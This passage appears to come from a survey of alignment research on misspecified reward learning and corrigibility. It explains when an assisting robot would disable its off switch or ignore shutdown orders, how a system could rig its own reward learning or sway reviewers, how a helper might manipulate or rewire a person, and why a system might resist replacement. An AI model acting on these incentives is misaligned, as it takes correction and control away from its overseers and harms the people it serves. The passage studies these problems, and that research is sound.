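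Better models can reduce these errors. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which combines and extends Skalse and Abate's work, suggests that better models are unlikely ever to eliminate them, except perhaps in very narrow domains. In their earlier 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate recommend examining a learned reward function carefully before relying on it, combining behavioural data with other sources, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward function.

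## Can a wrong assumption be corrected later?

Designers who expect some of their assumptions to be wrong can either make them permanent or let the system revise them. Making an assumption permanent amounts to giving every alternative a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. This protects the assumption from false data, but it also prevents a person's sincere remark from correcting it.

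Suppose instead that the designers set the odds at 99 to 1 that Ben wants cake, and have the system treat each expression of regret as 50 times more likely if he wants salad. After two Sundays, the odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of salad. The data have overturned the assumption about cake, but only because of the figure of 50, which is another hardcoded assumption about what his remarks mean. The designers could make that figure revisable too, but they would then need a rule for revising it, and eventually they have to stop at a rule that nothing revises. His purchases can't replace that rule, because they don't change the odds between explanations that fit them equally well.

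One candidate for the final rule is that a person telling the system to stop is evidence that the system is doing something wrong.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or announce its plan and wait for the person to switch it off or let it go ahead, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

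Suppose a helper is considering replacing Ben's cakes with salads for a month. It estimates a 70% chance that Ben wants this, which would make the change worth 10 to him, and a 30% chance that he doesn't, which would make it worth −15.

| Option | If Ben wants the change | If he does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 10 | 0, because he stops it | 7 |

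Waiting is better than acting by 4.5, which is the 30% chance of a mistake times the loss of 15 it would cause. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly.

People don't always decide correctly, so a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Suppose Ben makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether or not the plan is good.

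| Helper's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait, if Ben never errs | Wait, if Ben errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 5.85 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A helper that is 70% sure should still wait for Ben, but one that is 99% sure should bypass him. This is a problem if the confidence comes from a false assumption. After ten days of cake, the system that mistook Ben's weakness for a wish put the odds at 22,000 to 1 in favor of his wanting cake. With the same stakes, a helper that confident would wait only if Ben made fewer than one mistake in about 15,000 decisions.

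Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving the plan rises as the plan gets better. C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains by learning from the person's decision, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch were operated at random instead of by a person.

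Making the robot unsure of everything makes it less useful, because it then can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. The calculations also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

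The person also has to know enough to decide well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if the person and the AI system each see only part of the situation, the system may have reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, the helper may have read an ingredients list that it can't show to Ben. According to the paper, simple attempts to encourage deference can backfire here.

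*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot dealing with a person of limited rationality leaves its off-switch alone only if the robot is uncertain. Its example assumes that the robot and the person know the same prior, which the paper calls unlikely in real applications. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a value learner that shares a person's goals but has to learn what they are will shut down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the person has observed.

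### Should a system obey people who make mistakes?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's goals from the orders and then does what it thinks best. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. This robot can always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. As it learns, it ends up following only the orders that were best anyway.

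The proof assumes the robot has the right model. Suppose Ana can get home in 30, 40 or 50 minutes, and orders the 40-minute route because it passes the sea. If her navigation system considers nothing but travel time, it can conclude only that she likes short trips or long ones. Neither preference makes the 40-minute route the best choice, so the system will never rank the route she ordered above both others, however often she repeats the order.

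Milli and colleagues found in simulations that robots whose models lacked some of the features that mattered to the person obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but learned to improve on the person's orders. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few.

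They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it finds the reward function that best explains that order alone and checks whether this function would recommend the same action. The function's recommendation should nearly always match the order. If it often doesn't, as with Ana's 40-minute route, the model probably lacks something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

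### Errors that the system cannot notice

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot can pass this test and still be badly wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, models a person and a system that share a goal only the person knows. Suppose the navigation system's map treats the coast road and the motorway as a single road. Ana orders the coast road every day, and the system records that it predicted her perfectly. When the test period ends, it takes the motorway every time. If it confused shutting down with some other action in the same way, it could ignore every shutdown order while recording that it had obeyed.

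Carey's main example is a mistake in a single sign. A system can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so that the system values the risky action at 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which averages to a loss of 2.5 over all cases. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the system.

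| Shutdown arrangement | What the faulty system does when it should stop | Average value with the best instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Fixed code makes it obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Fixed code, but it can avoid the point where an order would reach it | Avoids that point | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a system without the fault | 0 |
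| The same, with a reward that makes up for what shutdown would cost it | Shuts down if avoiding the order costs it a little, but avoids the order if that pays a little | 0.9 or negative |

In the first row, the system has the correct prior over θ and can learn more about it, but it treats the formula that turns θ into value as certain. Uncertainty leads a system to accept correction only on the points where it is uncertain.

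Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when every other safeguard has failed, so the button shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward function being free of errors. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, in a system with no reason to remove it and a slight reason to keep it. The module would be a fixed assumption, but a much smaller one than a complete model of what people want. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

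*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether disobedience of this kind is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey holds. Disobedience is useful when a toddler gives the order, but not when the system has a wrong sign in its code. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to specified circumstances because the right response to a shutdown request may vary. It also drops an earlier requirement that systems never cause such requests, since a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do good by encouraging its own shutdown. Somebody still has to specify the circumstances, and a system that misjudges them could disobey a competent adult as it would a toddler.

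### When helping means taking over

A system that correctly infers a person's goals and weaknesses may have a reason to take decisions away from that person. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument against blind obedience. In an appendix, they consider an agent that can override a person's behaviour by means ranging from manipulative advertising to drugs and brain surgery.

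Suppose the helper has correctly worked out that Ben wants salad but can't resist cake. If it leaves him alone, he eats cake and gets a reward of −1 a day. If it hypnotises him into choosing salad, he gets 1 a day. Hypnotising him therefore raises his reward by 2 a day, although nobody has asked Ben whether he minds. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. The designers could add a reward for Ben making his own choices, but it would have to be more than 2 a day to prevent the hypnosis, and the helper can't infer the right amount from what he eats for lunch.

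A perfectly rational Ben is not safe either. Suppose he gets five salads a week, each worth 1. The helper could rewire him to want to press a button a thousand times a week instead. If this new wish were truly his, each press would also be worth 1. Even if the helper assigns that only a 1% probability, the expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, twice what the salads are worth. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a very large prize makes up for a very small probability.

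One proposal is to use regret to detect when an agent overrides a person's reward function, which it does by putting them in a situation where their own behaviour serves that function badly. Pressing the button would count as overriding if Ben really wants salad. But his behaviour afterwards also fits the explanation that he is rational and now loves buttons, which would make his regret zero. For the weak-willed Ben, the definition also has the awkward consequence that letting him eat cakes counts as overriding, because the agent could have made him more rational, but hypnotising him doesn't.

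### Learning processes that a system can steer

A revisable assumption gives a system another opportunity to influence what it learns. If Ben's remarks decide what counts as success, and cake is easier to supply than salad, the helper could ask for his opinion just after he has enjoyed a slice of cake, when he is more likely to favor it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it.

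Armstrong and colleagues illustrate what they call a *riggable* process with a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to become. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The process is riggable if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", because the child can then choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under either career, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. The child would accept this certain loss only to get the preferred answer.

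They define two conditions that a better process could meet. A process is *unriggable* if the average of the reward functions that the system expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the system can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where h is what the system has done and seen, and the sum runs over every way μ that the world might be.

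Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule and earn the reward if its side loses. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will reverse the rule.

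Armstrong and colleagues remove the influence with a counterfactual. An AI system that has to maximise whatever reward function an envelope contains in an hour can write one itself and put it in. Doing so achieves nothing if the system instead has to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on. They tested the idea in a small grid where an agent could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 per move. The counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would give if it went straight to her, and the researchers judged both agents by that answer.

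| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each "banker" or "doctor", independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
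| Both the same, but it doesn't know which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent knows what answer it would get. But until it asks, its reward is an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, so the money is worth 5, and asking would only reduce that.

Preventing a system from steering its own correction also makes it harder for people to correct it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If they choose the mother and she is wrong, the agent will keep following her answer. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

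### Whose preferences count when they change?

An uninfluenceable process learns a fact that the system can't change, but people's preferences do change, partly because of the systems they use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 under his original preferences, and each later exposure scores 100 under his new preferences. A recommender that maximizes his total satisfaction, scoring each step by the preferences he has at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

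Suppose we know all the preferences Bob could come to have and exactly what would cause each one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what a system should then do.

| Standard | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Judge each moment by his preferences at that moment | Rewards changing him into someone easier to please |
| Judge everything by his final preferences | Ignores any earlier objection to changing him |
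| Judge everything by his initial preferences | Can lock him into views he would have outgrown |
| Use the preferences he would have had without the system | Gives up on helping him improve on them, and can still reward influence |
| Satisfy his current preferences, but never alter how they develop | May permit little except inaction |
| Plan only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards clickbait |
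| Use one privileged set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Do only what is at least as good as inaction by every set | May permit only inaction |

Using initial preferences as the standard can also push people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

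The examples are very simple, but they are enough to show that each standard can fail. More information about Bob would not determine which standard to use. The same numbers could describe exercise instead of conspiracy theories, since someone may hate exercise at first and love it once they are fit, and many people would approve of that influence. So the choice among the eight standards is a normative assumption, even for a system that can predict every change in what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

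### Broad priors, caution and human review

A designer who doesn't want to rely on one assumption can give some weight to many. Milli and colleagues found that extra features did much less harm than missing ones, which supports this approach. But Carey points out that considering every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable. Engineers therefore have to use approximations, any of which can accidentally exclude some possibilities. Even if the right explanation isn't excluded, the system needs a further assumption to choose it.

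The system could instead act only in ways that are acceptable under every remaining explanation, as in the last of the eight standards. If those include everything that fits Ben's behaviour, this rule forbids all useful action, because R and −R both fit, and any action that is better than inaction under one is worse under the other. The rule becomes useful only after a normative assumption has excluded the reversed explanations. For instance, if the designers are sure that Ben wants to stay alive, the helper can throw out a poisonous salad without knowing whether he prefers cake. The designers also have to decide what counts as inaction. If the helper has always stocked the fridge with cake, inaction could mean continuing to stock it or leaving it empty.

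Another way to limit the damage from a wrong assumption is to separate shutdown from everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a robot assists a person whose preferences it has to learn. It requires, among other things, that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the robot's other acts be independent. This might prevent the kind of error Carey describes from affecting how the robot responds to a shutdown order. But it is doubtful that people's preferences are independent in this way, since Ben may want the helper to shut down precisely because it is ordering cake.

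Human review is the most flexible of these options, since reviewers can notice a problem that no designer thought of. They can read the assumptions, test them on cases where people agree about the answer, and change them. But reviewers may overlook the same things the designers did, and they often see only what the system shows them. If the system's reward depends on their verdict, it also has an incentive to influence them.

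One compromise is to let reviewers change the assumptions only between versions, and to judge each version by the assumptions it started with. A version would then gain nothing by persuading reviewers to adopt an easier goal. But a replacement that pursued a different goal might do worse by the current version's standards, so the current version would have a reason to resist being replaced. A verified shutdown module would solve this problem only if the system could not bypass the module.
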